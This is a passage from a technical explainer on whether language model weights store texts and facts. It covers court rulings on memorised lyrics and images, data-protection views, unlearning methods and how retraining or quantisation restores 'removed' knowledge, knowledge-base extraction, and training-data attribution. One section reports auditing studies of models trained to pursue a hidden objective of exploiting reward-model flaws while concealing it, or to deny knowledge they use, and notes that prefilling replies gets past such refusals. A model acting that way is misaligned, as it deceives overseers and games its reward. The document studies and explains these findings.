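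These books are the best evidence that weights can hold particular items from the training data. A memorized book still differs from a row in a table, because the key is the preceding text and the model has to reproduce the book one token at a time. Nobody has located a block of weights that holds only *1984*.

### Do the weights contain the work?

Copyright law protects the wording of a text but not the facts it reports. A publisher therefore has no copyright claim over a model that stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but a model that recites song lyrics may infringe copyright. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions within days of each other on whether a model is a copy of works it trained on.

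GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. As Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, but OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns and no specific texts. The court relied on research into memorisation and on the chatbot's answers to simple requests for the lyrics. Those answers contained long, recognisable stretches of the songs' words, too complex to be coincidence. The court concluded that the parameters contained the lyrics, and that storing a work as numerical probabilities still fixes it. GEMA did not have to show where in the model each lyric was.

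OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the judges held that this exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model.

In the London case, Getty Images, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. The High Court accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that any infringing copy must at some point have contained the work. The judge contrasted the model with a memory chip in an earlier case, which was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Stable Diffusion had been trained on Getty's pictures, but in her view the finished weights had never stored them.

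The London and Munich courts had different facts before them, so their rulings need not conflict over how neural networks work. In London, both sides agreed that the weights did not store the visual information in the pictures. Getty argued that a model made by copying counts as an infringing copy even if it stores none of the copied work. The High Court therefore never had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work stores it, whereas in Munich the lyrics the model reproduced were the main evidence.

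The Munich court went further in a ruling on 31 July 2026 against Suno, a service that generates songs. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that the court considered a stored work a copy even if users can't see it, provided that a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. The court compared the model with JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard some of the original and keep numbers that software can use to rebuild a recognisable version.

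The comparison with an MP3 file works well for retrieval but less well for storage. An MP3 file holds one song, and its owner can delete it without affecting other songs. A model's weights hold many texts, along with the grammar and general knowledge needed to produce them. That difference may not matter under copyright law, since a copy mixed in with other material is still a copy.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a legal commentary, objects that the ability to reproduce a work doesn't show that the model stores it in the relevant sense. It notes that, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold roughly 450 megabytes, a tiny part of its training data. This is a good argument that a model doesn't hold all of that data, but a weak one that it doesn't hold an individual book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters and would fit into 450 megabytes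 more than 1,600 times, even uncompressed.

None of these rulings is final. OpenAI has appealed and says the court misunderstood how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Suno has also announced an appeal. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the London trial judge, Smith (2025), gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about the question. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing the following year.

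The EU's highest court may settle part of the dispute. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, its adviser Szpunar (2026) considered a Hungarian publisher's claim over Google's Gemini chatbot. He advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He still said that, in his view, training involves acts of reproduction. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* reports that he also thinks the data-mining exception generally permits training unless rights-holders have opted out. His opinion favours developers more than the Munich rulings do. It isn't binding, and Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expected a judgment within months.

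American cases have mostly been about fair use, a defence that can excuse copying. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) describes two trial judges who found that training language models on books could be fair use, though one warned that better evidence of market harm might change the result. Cooper and colleagues think their measurements support arguments on both sides. A model may well be a copy of *Harry Potter*, and a court could order such a model destroyed. But memorisation varies so much from book to book that thousands of authors can't easily sue as one group.

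### Do the weights contain personal data?

European data protection law gives people rights over information about them, including a right to have it erased in some circumstances. If a model's weights contain personal data, those rights may apply to the model itself.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models don't store personal data. Tokens are often only fragments of names, and training turns the relations between them into numbers. The authority holds that none of those numbers is information about an identifiable person, so merely storing a model isn't processing personal data. People can still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

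The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different approach that December in Opinion 28/2024. It said that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant, considering all means reasonably likely to be used.

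Hamburg looked at the form of the stored numbers, while the Board looked at what people can get out of them. The extraction experiments support the Board's approach. Llama 3.1 70B also holds *Harry Potter* only as numbers that relate fragments of words, yet people can extract the book almost intact. A practical drawback of the Board's test is that a model may pass it only until somebody invents a better extraction method.

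The Board also said that if a developer has processed data unlawfully, an authority could order it to erase the dataset or even the model. An order to erase one person's data from the weights would be less drastic, but it is unclear whether anyone could carry it out.

### What deletion would mean

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Suppose a developer trained on a dataset $D$ and now has to forget a part of it, $F$. Exact unlearning produces a model that could equally have come from training on

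$$D\setminus F$$

which is everything in $D$ except $F$. The obvious way to do this is to retrain from the beginning without $F$, at the full cost of the original training.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation than full retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a text, the developer then retrains only the model that learned from it. The guarantee is as strong as with full retraining, but each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model that benefits from seeing all of it.

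Even when exact unlearning removes a text, the model may still hold what it says, because other training texts may repeat it. Phi 4 had not trained on the whole of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but Cooper and colleagues could still extract from the model a few passages that the book quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. These passages are all over the web, so removing the book from Llama's training data would leave them in place too. Similarly, deleting one newspaper article about a birthday leaves the date in every other article that mentions it.

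### Pushing a text out of the weights

Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little further, which takes far less compute than retraining it from scratch. Most methods combine a loss on the texts to forget with a loss on ordinary texts, which is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Three kinds of forgetting loss are common.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally raises the probability of a text $y$ after a prompt $x$, and this method lowers it by minimising

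$$L_{\text{GA}}=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The logarithm has no lower limit, so further changes can keep lowering the loss long after the model has stopped producing the text, and those changes can wreck the rest of the model.

Preference-style losses treat the text as a rejected answer. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues compare its current probability with its probability in the original model, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

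$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the push on each text weakens. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the push is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times as strong as under gradient ascent. The two methods push equally hard at the start, when $r=1$. With $\beta=1$, once the text has become a hundred times less likely, the preference-style push is only about 2% as strong as gradient ascent's. The method therefore damages the model more slowly, though it still acts only on the probability of an answer.

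Other methods redirect the network's internal vectors. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced one called RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. With $h_\theta$ for the vectors at a chosen layer and $h_{\text{ref}}$ for the same vectors in the original model, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\|h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}})-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}})-h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2$$

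The first term pushes the vectors for unwanted subjects towards a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, so that later layers receive something close to noise. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the vectors for other subjects where they were. In a model with 7 billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on the benchmark's biology questions from about 64% to about 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one point.

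Measured by questions alone, that looks like a successful deletion, but RMU may only have hidden the knowledge.

### When the removed knowledge comes back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If a model unlearns the dates of 1,000 events and is then retrained on 800 of them, it can recover the other 200 only if its weights still hold information about them.

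With the methods the researchers tested, this retraining restored 88% of the models' original accuracy on facts from pretraining. The tested facts were absent from the retraining data, so they must have survived in the weights, and unlearning had mostly stopped the models from retrieving them. Facts that the researchers had added by finetuning were easier to remove, which matters because many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts added that way.

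Łucki, Wei and colleagues similarly found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that, after RMU, finetuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject restored most of what the model had apparently lost. So few unrelated examples can't have taught the model the subject again.

Knowledge that a model was trained to forget can sometimes return without further training. Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that they take up less memory. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantisation rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models trained to forget while keeping their other abilities retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to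 four bits per weight.

These failures are consistent with earlier editing experiments, which suggested that a change in one layer can override a fact stored in another without erasing it. They also follow from the objectives, since every loss above can be lowered by changing the model's outputs or the vectors at one layer. The smallest change that does this is unlikely to remove everything the weights hold about the subject.

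A more drastic approach is to discard the weights after unlearning and train a new network to imitate the model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). The new network never receives the suppressed knowledge, because the old model's outputs don't contain it. In small tests with languages and arithmetic, relearning the removed skill was much harder for the new network. A variant partly scrambled the old weights, then trained them to imitate the unlearned model. It came close to the robustness of retraining without the data, but still needed 60% to 80% as much computation.

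### Leaving the text out of training

Developers can try to keep knowledge out of a model, since it is so hard to remove later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

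The filtered models also resisted the kind of retraining that undoes unlearning. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times what models protected by existing methods applied after training could withstand. This time the retraining data did contain the subject, so the models had to learn it much as they would any new material.

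Filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and no change to the weights could prevent this. A model with a search tool may therefore answer questions about a subject filtered out of its training data. A filter can also miss documents, and a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from scattered hints, as when one identified an unnamed city as Paris from its distances to other cities.

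A developer may be able to reduce recitation without removing a whole work, by deleting repeated passages from the training data. When Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, the resulting models produced memorised text about a tenth as often. A model could then still learn about language and plot from a novel, with less risk of reciting it. Deduplication works less well for famous lines, which appear in thousands of otherwise different documents.

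Both remedies require the developer to know what to leave out before training starts. A songwriter's complaint or a request for erasure usually arrives after the model is in use. The developer can then block the text in the model's output, which leaves the weights unchanged, or remove it from the training data and wait for the next model.

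## Can an auditor list what a model knows, trace its source and find what it withholds?

A developer asked to remove something from a model first has to find out whether the model holds it. A database administrator can print a whole table, look up where a row came from and check for rows that ordinary users can't see. Researchers have tried to do all three with language models.

### Letting each answer supply the next question

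A benchmark covers only the facts its designers thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, got around this by letting the model choose the subjects. Their method, GPTKB, has four steps:

1. Ask the model for everything it knows about one starting subject, as fact triples. They started with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945.
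2. Have the model pick out the objects that are named entities, such as MIT, and set aside dates, numbers and general phrases.
3. Ask the same question about each new entity, and keep going.
4. Merge relations whose names mean nearly the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. Ten rounds of questions took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. Anyone can search the triples with an ordinary database query.

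An auditor can use such a list to answer questions that the model can't. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew and got no useful answer. The list has 1.2 million. It also contains things nobody would have thought to test for, including 37,338 file names of logos.

About three-quarters of the triples are right. Another model compared 1,000 of them with web search results and marked 75.5% true and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 found 75% correct and 14% wrong. The errors usually concern real subjects. For example, the list gives William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district.

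Ghosh and colleagues contrast this accuracy with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and conclude that benchmarks make models look more accurate than they are. But the two figures measure different things. MMLU questions have four options, one of which is right, while GPTKB is built by prompting the model for as many facts as possible about subjects that are often obscure.

### A name is not a key

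GPTKB v1.5 identifies each entity by its name, which causes two kinds of error. One entity can have several entries, and Ghosh and colleagues found that this inflates the entity count by at least 2%. They counted only alternative names that the list itself records, so the true figure is probably higher. The original GPTKB had five entries for the river Elbe, three giving its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. The opposite error is to merge different things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich*.

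A newer version gives each entity an identifier and a short description, as Wikidata does. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built it from GPT-5.1 for $6,992. A smaller model compared each new name with similar existing entries, using the triple in which it appeared as context. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. With names as identifiers, the eurozone had 365 members. The new version has 30, and the real number is 21. The identifiers exist only in the extracted list, though, and GPT-5.1 itself still has only names.

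Reviewers judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples in the new version to be true, and an automated check of 1,000 triples gave 92.8%. Some of the apparent improvement over v1.5 may come from how the triples were graded. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the automated figure fell to 80.0% when the grader saw each triple without its subject's description.

Merging duplicates doesn't fill in missing facts. Only 16% of the marriages in v1.5 appear under both spouses. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing reverse statements. It named the right spouse 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and otherwise named the wrong person. This is what we would expect from the reversal curse, and it means an auditor can't complete the list just by asking about the gaps.

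### A million articles, and how much of them anyone can check

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used the same kind of expansion to have models write encyclopaedia articles, with each link in an article suggesting a new subject. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and two open models wrote about 120,000 each. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided.

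The undecided claims are difficult to interpret because Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts them, so they could be obscure truths or plausible inventions. In *LLMPEDIA*, a guide to the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) describe the model's main failure as "silence, not error", but the model did make these claims, and the silence was Wikipedia's. The supported share falls from 94% for articles one link away from the starting subject to 56% at six links, while the contradicted share stays at 2% or less. We would expect this pattern if the model knew a lot about obscure subjects, but also if it made things up that nobody had written about.

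The three models also wrote about different subjects. All of them started from Vannevar Bush, but only 7.3% of the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appear in all three collections. This low overlap doesn't show that their knowledge differs as much, because each model followed its own links and the researchers stopped the expansion before it was complete.

### Stored facts or answers made to order?

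The number of rows a database returns doesn't depend on how many the user expects. GPTKB's prompt tells the model that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts and a less popular one only 5 or 10. In the original list, built from GPT-4o-mini, 860,000 entities had 10 triples and 66,000 had 50, and most of the others were close to one of these numbers. The length of an entry seems to depend heavily on the prompt, so it's a poor measure of how much the weights hold about the subject.

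Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether a second list would match the first. They had GPT-4.1-mini list everything about ancient Babylon ten times, with identical settings and randomness set to zero. The lists were similar in length, averaging about 1,670 entities, but only about a third of the entities in two lists combined appeared in both, so each list contained about half of the other. Some mismatches were probably differences in wording, since 152 of the 1,060 entities in the first run that had no exact match in the second had a very close one. Others were real omissions. For example, two runs gave the same seven facts about the Celestial Bull, and the other eight gave none.

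Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If two lists of 1,670 entities have 830 in common, the estimate for the total is

$$N\approx\frac{1670\times1670}{830}\approx3{,}360$$

so one run would have found about half of what the model could produce. The method assumes that every entity is equally likely to turn up. In fact popular ones turn up more often, which makes the estimate too low, while reworded names and inventions make it too high. It gives only a rough idea of how incomplete a single list is.

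An entity was often missing only because the entity that would have led to it was missing too. Prompting the model about it directly might have produced a good description.

Some attempts to list what a model knows about a topic never finish. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities on Babylon, including off-topic ones such as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. GPT-4.1-mini finished in English but not in Italian, where it kept producing variants such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". These can't all be separate stored records, and the network keeps generating new text for as long as someone prompts it.

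Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining several runs, and their final lists keep only triples that appeared in at least three of the ten. This removes one-off inventions, but not guesses that a model makes every time, such as BERT's guesses about people with Italian-sounding surnames. Some entries also look as if the model composed them when prompted rather than retrieving them from its weights, such as the triple (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple) in GPTKB 2.0.

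### Which training text did an answer come from?

Modern knowledge bases can attach a reference to each statement when someone enters it. GPTKB 2.0 also has a "provenance" feature, but it records which question produced an entry and how the software matched the names, not the training text behind the fact.

Influence functions try to recover that link afterwards. They estimate how much the model's loss on an answer $q$ would change if a training document $d$ had counted slightly more:

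$$\Delta L(q)\;\propto\;-\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(d)$ gives the direction in which the loss on the document rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients for the document and the answer point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more probable. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the overall training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives less weight to directions that the rest of the data already constrains, much as the inverse of $C$ does in ROME.

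For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023 for models with billions of weights, but compared only a few answers with a small part of the training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-weight model. Its method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, and the index takes up 87 terabytes.

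Researchers traced 5,415 facts to compare TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. They also measured how much one more training step on each of the ten highest-ranked passages for a fact raised the probability of the answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
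| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the model. For most facts, the most influential passage didn't state the fact at all. The researchers scored each fact 1 if the top passage stated it, 1/2 if the first passage to do so came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. TrackStar's average was 0.338. Even if every point of that came from top-ranked passages, the top passage would have stated the fact in only about 34% of cases, so it failed to in at least 66%. (Another model decided whether a passage stated the fact, and it made some mistakes.)

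Some of these passages support a reasonable guess. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the first name, which would be useful for an auditor to know because it can't be seen from the answer alone. Other results are noise, such as a podcast about comics and video games that ranked as the top source for Cadillac's founding in Detroit.

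TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for larger models and those trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller for current models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Influence scores also depend on random choices made during training, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), so tracing the same fact in a second model trained on the same data might lead to different documents.

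A widely known fact is especially hard to trace because it has no single source. If a thousand documents give the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero, even though together they make the model answer "Paris". A reference in a database avoids this problem because it records where a curator found the fact, whether or not other sources repeat it.

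### Searching trillions of words in seconds

The other approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For the largest model they covered, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, it goes to the place where the phrase would fall in that order. If the phrase isn't there, the neighbouring entries show how much of its beginning appears in the data. The tool repeats this from every position in the model's reply, keeps the long stretches that contain unusual words, and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

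When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and users could open the web pages they came from. The match shows that the sentence was available during training, but not that the model learned the fact from those pages or that the pages are right. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as citations for it.

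Exact matching also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace had trouble tracing longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables, because each new name breaks up the match.

Text matching and influence functions both need the training documents, and influence functions also need the weights. Most leading developers publish neither, so outsiders can't trace an answer from GPT-5 to its source or show that no source exists. Asking the model for a reference doesn't help, because the model generates the reference too. If GPT-3's training data had been public, the researchers who wondered why it placed Alan Turing's death in Warrington could at least have searched it for both names.

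### Looking for what a model won't say

A list made by asking a model questions leaves out whatever the model has learned not to reveal. To test whether auditors could find such things, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it on synthetic documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it also exploited others it had seen only in the documents. The model also learned not to reveal that it aimed to exploit these flaws.

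Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim, using methods that included searching the training data, sparse autoencoders and behavioural tests. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but all four teams examined the same model, and that model did have a hidden aim. The exercise didn't measure how often a team would report a hidden aim in a model that had none.

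In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but wouldn't state the user's gender. The most effective technique overall was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often gets past the point where it would have refused. An auditor can do this without access to the weights, although many commercial services don't let users write part of the reply.

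Other tools, like the probes that found hidden knowledge, look inside the network. A probe answers one fixed question, such as whether a statement is true. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's internal vectors as input and answer any question about them in words. It could recover facts that finetuning had added to the other model, even when the text that model was reading didn't mention them. An auditor still has to check its answers, because a language model can produce a fluent answer even when the vectors contain nothing relevant.

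### Finding an edited fact

A planted fact is much easier to find if the auditor has a copy of the original weights. Subtracting the original matrix $W$ from the matrix $\hat W$ that ROME has edited leaves only the update, $L\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. Multiplying this on the right by $C$ gives $L\,k_*^{\top}$, in which every row is a multiple of the edited subject's key. In the toy memory, the edit that changed the first value from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$ without affecting the second gives

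$$\hat W-W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad(\hat W-W)\,C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of the result is $(1,0)$, the key of the edited fact. In a real model, the auditor would have to estimate $C$ and then compare the recovered key with the keys of likely subjects, such as the Space Needle.

Anyone can compare a modified copy of an open model with the original. Without the original, an auditor has to look for traces of the edit in the modified weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* that ROME leaves a distinctive pattern in the matrix it changes, and that they could usually work out the inserted answer from the edited weights. A claim planted by training on synthetic documents is harder to undo this way, because the training usually changes many matrices and no single row or column represents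 the claim.

### How much is a clean audit worth?

As with memorised books, getting a long passage or an unguessable fact out of a model proves that it was there, while finding nothing is weaker evidence. How weak depends on how often the audit would have found something that was there. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model holds the content, and $d$ the chance that the audit finds it if so. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

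$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi=50\%$ and $d=75\%$, a clean audit lowers the probability to 20%. A second clean audit with the same success rate would lower it to about 6%, but only if the two audits' chances of missing the content were independent. Auditors who ask similar questions will tend to miss the same things. For content that neither audit can find, $d$ is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

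Using a different kind of test therefore helps more than repeating the same one. An auditor with access to the weights can retrain a copy of the model on related facts, which has brought back much of what unlearning seemed to remove. But nobody knows $d$ for a real model, because researchers can measure it only on content they planted. Content the model learned in ordinary training may be harder to find.

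## What is gained by keeping facts outside the weights?

A network is hard to audit and correct largely because its facts are in its weights. A developer can instead keep the facts in a separate database that the network queries, and use the weights for language and reasoning. How closely the combined system behaves like a database depends on how the two are connected and on which facts the weights still store.

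### Adding documents to the prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds passages related to the user's question in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An administrator can update the collection without changing the weights, and users can check the passages themselves. SCR, the method described earlier that outperformed the weight editors, works this way.

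Retrieval can supply much of the knowledge that a model's weights lack. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) added four Wikipedia passages to each prompt for a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights. Its accuracy on PopQA questions about obscure subjects rose from 19.1% to 37.5%. On T-REx, the Wikidata part of LAMA, it rose from 28.4% to 75.8%, probably because the test sentences come from Wikipedia and the search could find the originals.

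But the model also learned facts in training, so any answer could come from either the documents or the weights. If an administrator removes a document, the weights may still supply the facts it contained.

### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Their limited memory language models train on text with lookups written into it:

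> Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The brackets contain a query, which consists of an entity and a relation, and the value that the database returns.

To produce such text, the researchers had GPT-4o annotate 1,000 documents, then used a second model to discard the least predictable tenth of the lookups. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), explains that GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so some of its lookups were for things that nothing earlier in the text suggested. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the remaining annotations and used it to add lookups to about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. These lookups also supplied the database's 54.6 million triples.

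The models then train from scratch on the annotated text with the loss

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and 1 for nearly all others. Training therefore never rewards the model for predicting the date inside the brackets. It does reward the model for writing the query and for repeating the date in the sentence, but the date is by then a few tokens back in the context, so the model can copy it without having stored it.

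When the finished model generates text, a lookup has four steps:

1. The model writes as usual until it produces a marker that opens a lookup.
2. It writes an entity and a relation, such as "Napoleon" and "Birth Date".
3. Other software turns this query into a vector and finds the stored entry with the most similar one. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.6, the software inserts that entry's value into the text. Otherwise it inserts "unknown".
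4. The model continues writing, with the value in its context.

An ordinary network has no explicit marker for a missing entry. The word "unknown" serves as one, although Zhao and colleagues had not trained their models to handle it.

Step 3 is less exact than a lookup by primary key. The annotating model was not restricted to a fixed list of relation names, and the database has 8.5 million of them for 9.5 million entities. A query can therefore match the wrong entry. In one generated biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, a lookup for the year he joined his club returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The model then wrote "2013", which did not come from the database. A smaller version of the model gave the date as July 2015.

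### Smaller models and instant deletion

Zhao and colleagues compared their models with ordinary ones trained on the same text without lookups. The figures are percentages. The biography column gives the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supported.

| Model | Biographies | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited memory, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
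| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The limited memory model came close to Llama 2 on the first two tests with about an eighteenth of the weights, and did much better on obscure subjects. That count excludes the database, though. About two-thirds of the claims in the model's biographies still had no support. It did about as well as the ordinary model on tests of general language understanding.

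With the database switched off, the limited memory model's T-REx score fell to 38.5%, well below the ordinary model's, so the training kept many facts out of the weights. Its biography score fell to 12.8%, just below the ordinary model's. Either the weights had stored some of those facts, or both models scored mainly on claims that are easy to guess. Finetuning on invented authors gave clearer evidence. A model trained the ordinary way soon learned to predict facts about them, while a model trained with the mask remained poor at it.

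Facts kept outside the weights can be deleted without training. Zhao and colleagues removed the database entries for 5% of the questions about the invented authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never had those facts, and the deletion did not affect the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimization, the unlearning method described earlier, made the model it was applied to less useful on the same benchmark.

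This was a favourable case because the researchers assumed that the database held every fact about the authors. In ordinary text, the annotating model will miss some facts. The network then learns those facts in its weights, and deleting a row from the database doesn't remove them.

### Querying with a vector

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with a vector. When the model produces the marker for a fact, the software takes the network's last internal vector at that point and searches an index for the closest key. The value stored under that key is a short piece of text from a source document, so it doesn't have to fit a triple.

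To make the vectors useful as queries, the researchers paired each fact in the training text with a question that it answers. If $f$ is the vector at the fact and $q$ the vector for its question, training reduces

$$-\log\frac{e^{f\cdot q/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f\cdot q_k/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers all the questions in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when $f$ is closer to its own question than to the others. (The full version also matches questions to facts.)

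A model with 360 million weights and an index of 240 million entries correctly answered 21.7% of the difficult questions in SimpleQA Verified, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is about the level of GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, two much larger models that are no longer current. But the benchmark is meant to measure what models recall from their weights, and this model also had its index.

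The design is less orderly than a database. People can read the values and trace them to documents, but they can't read the keys. The index also has an entry for every annotated mention of a fact, so a fact that appears in 50 articles has 50 entries, and there is no single record to correct.

### Connecting an existing model to an existing database

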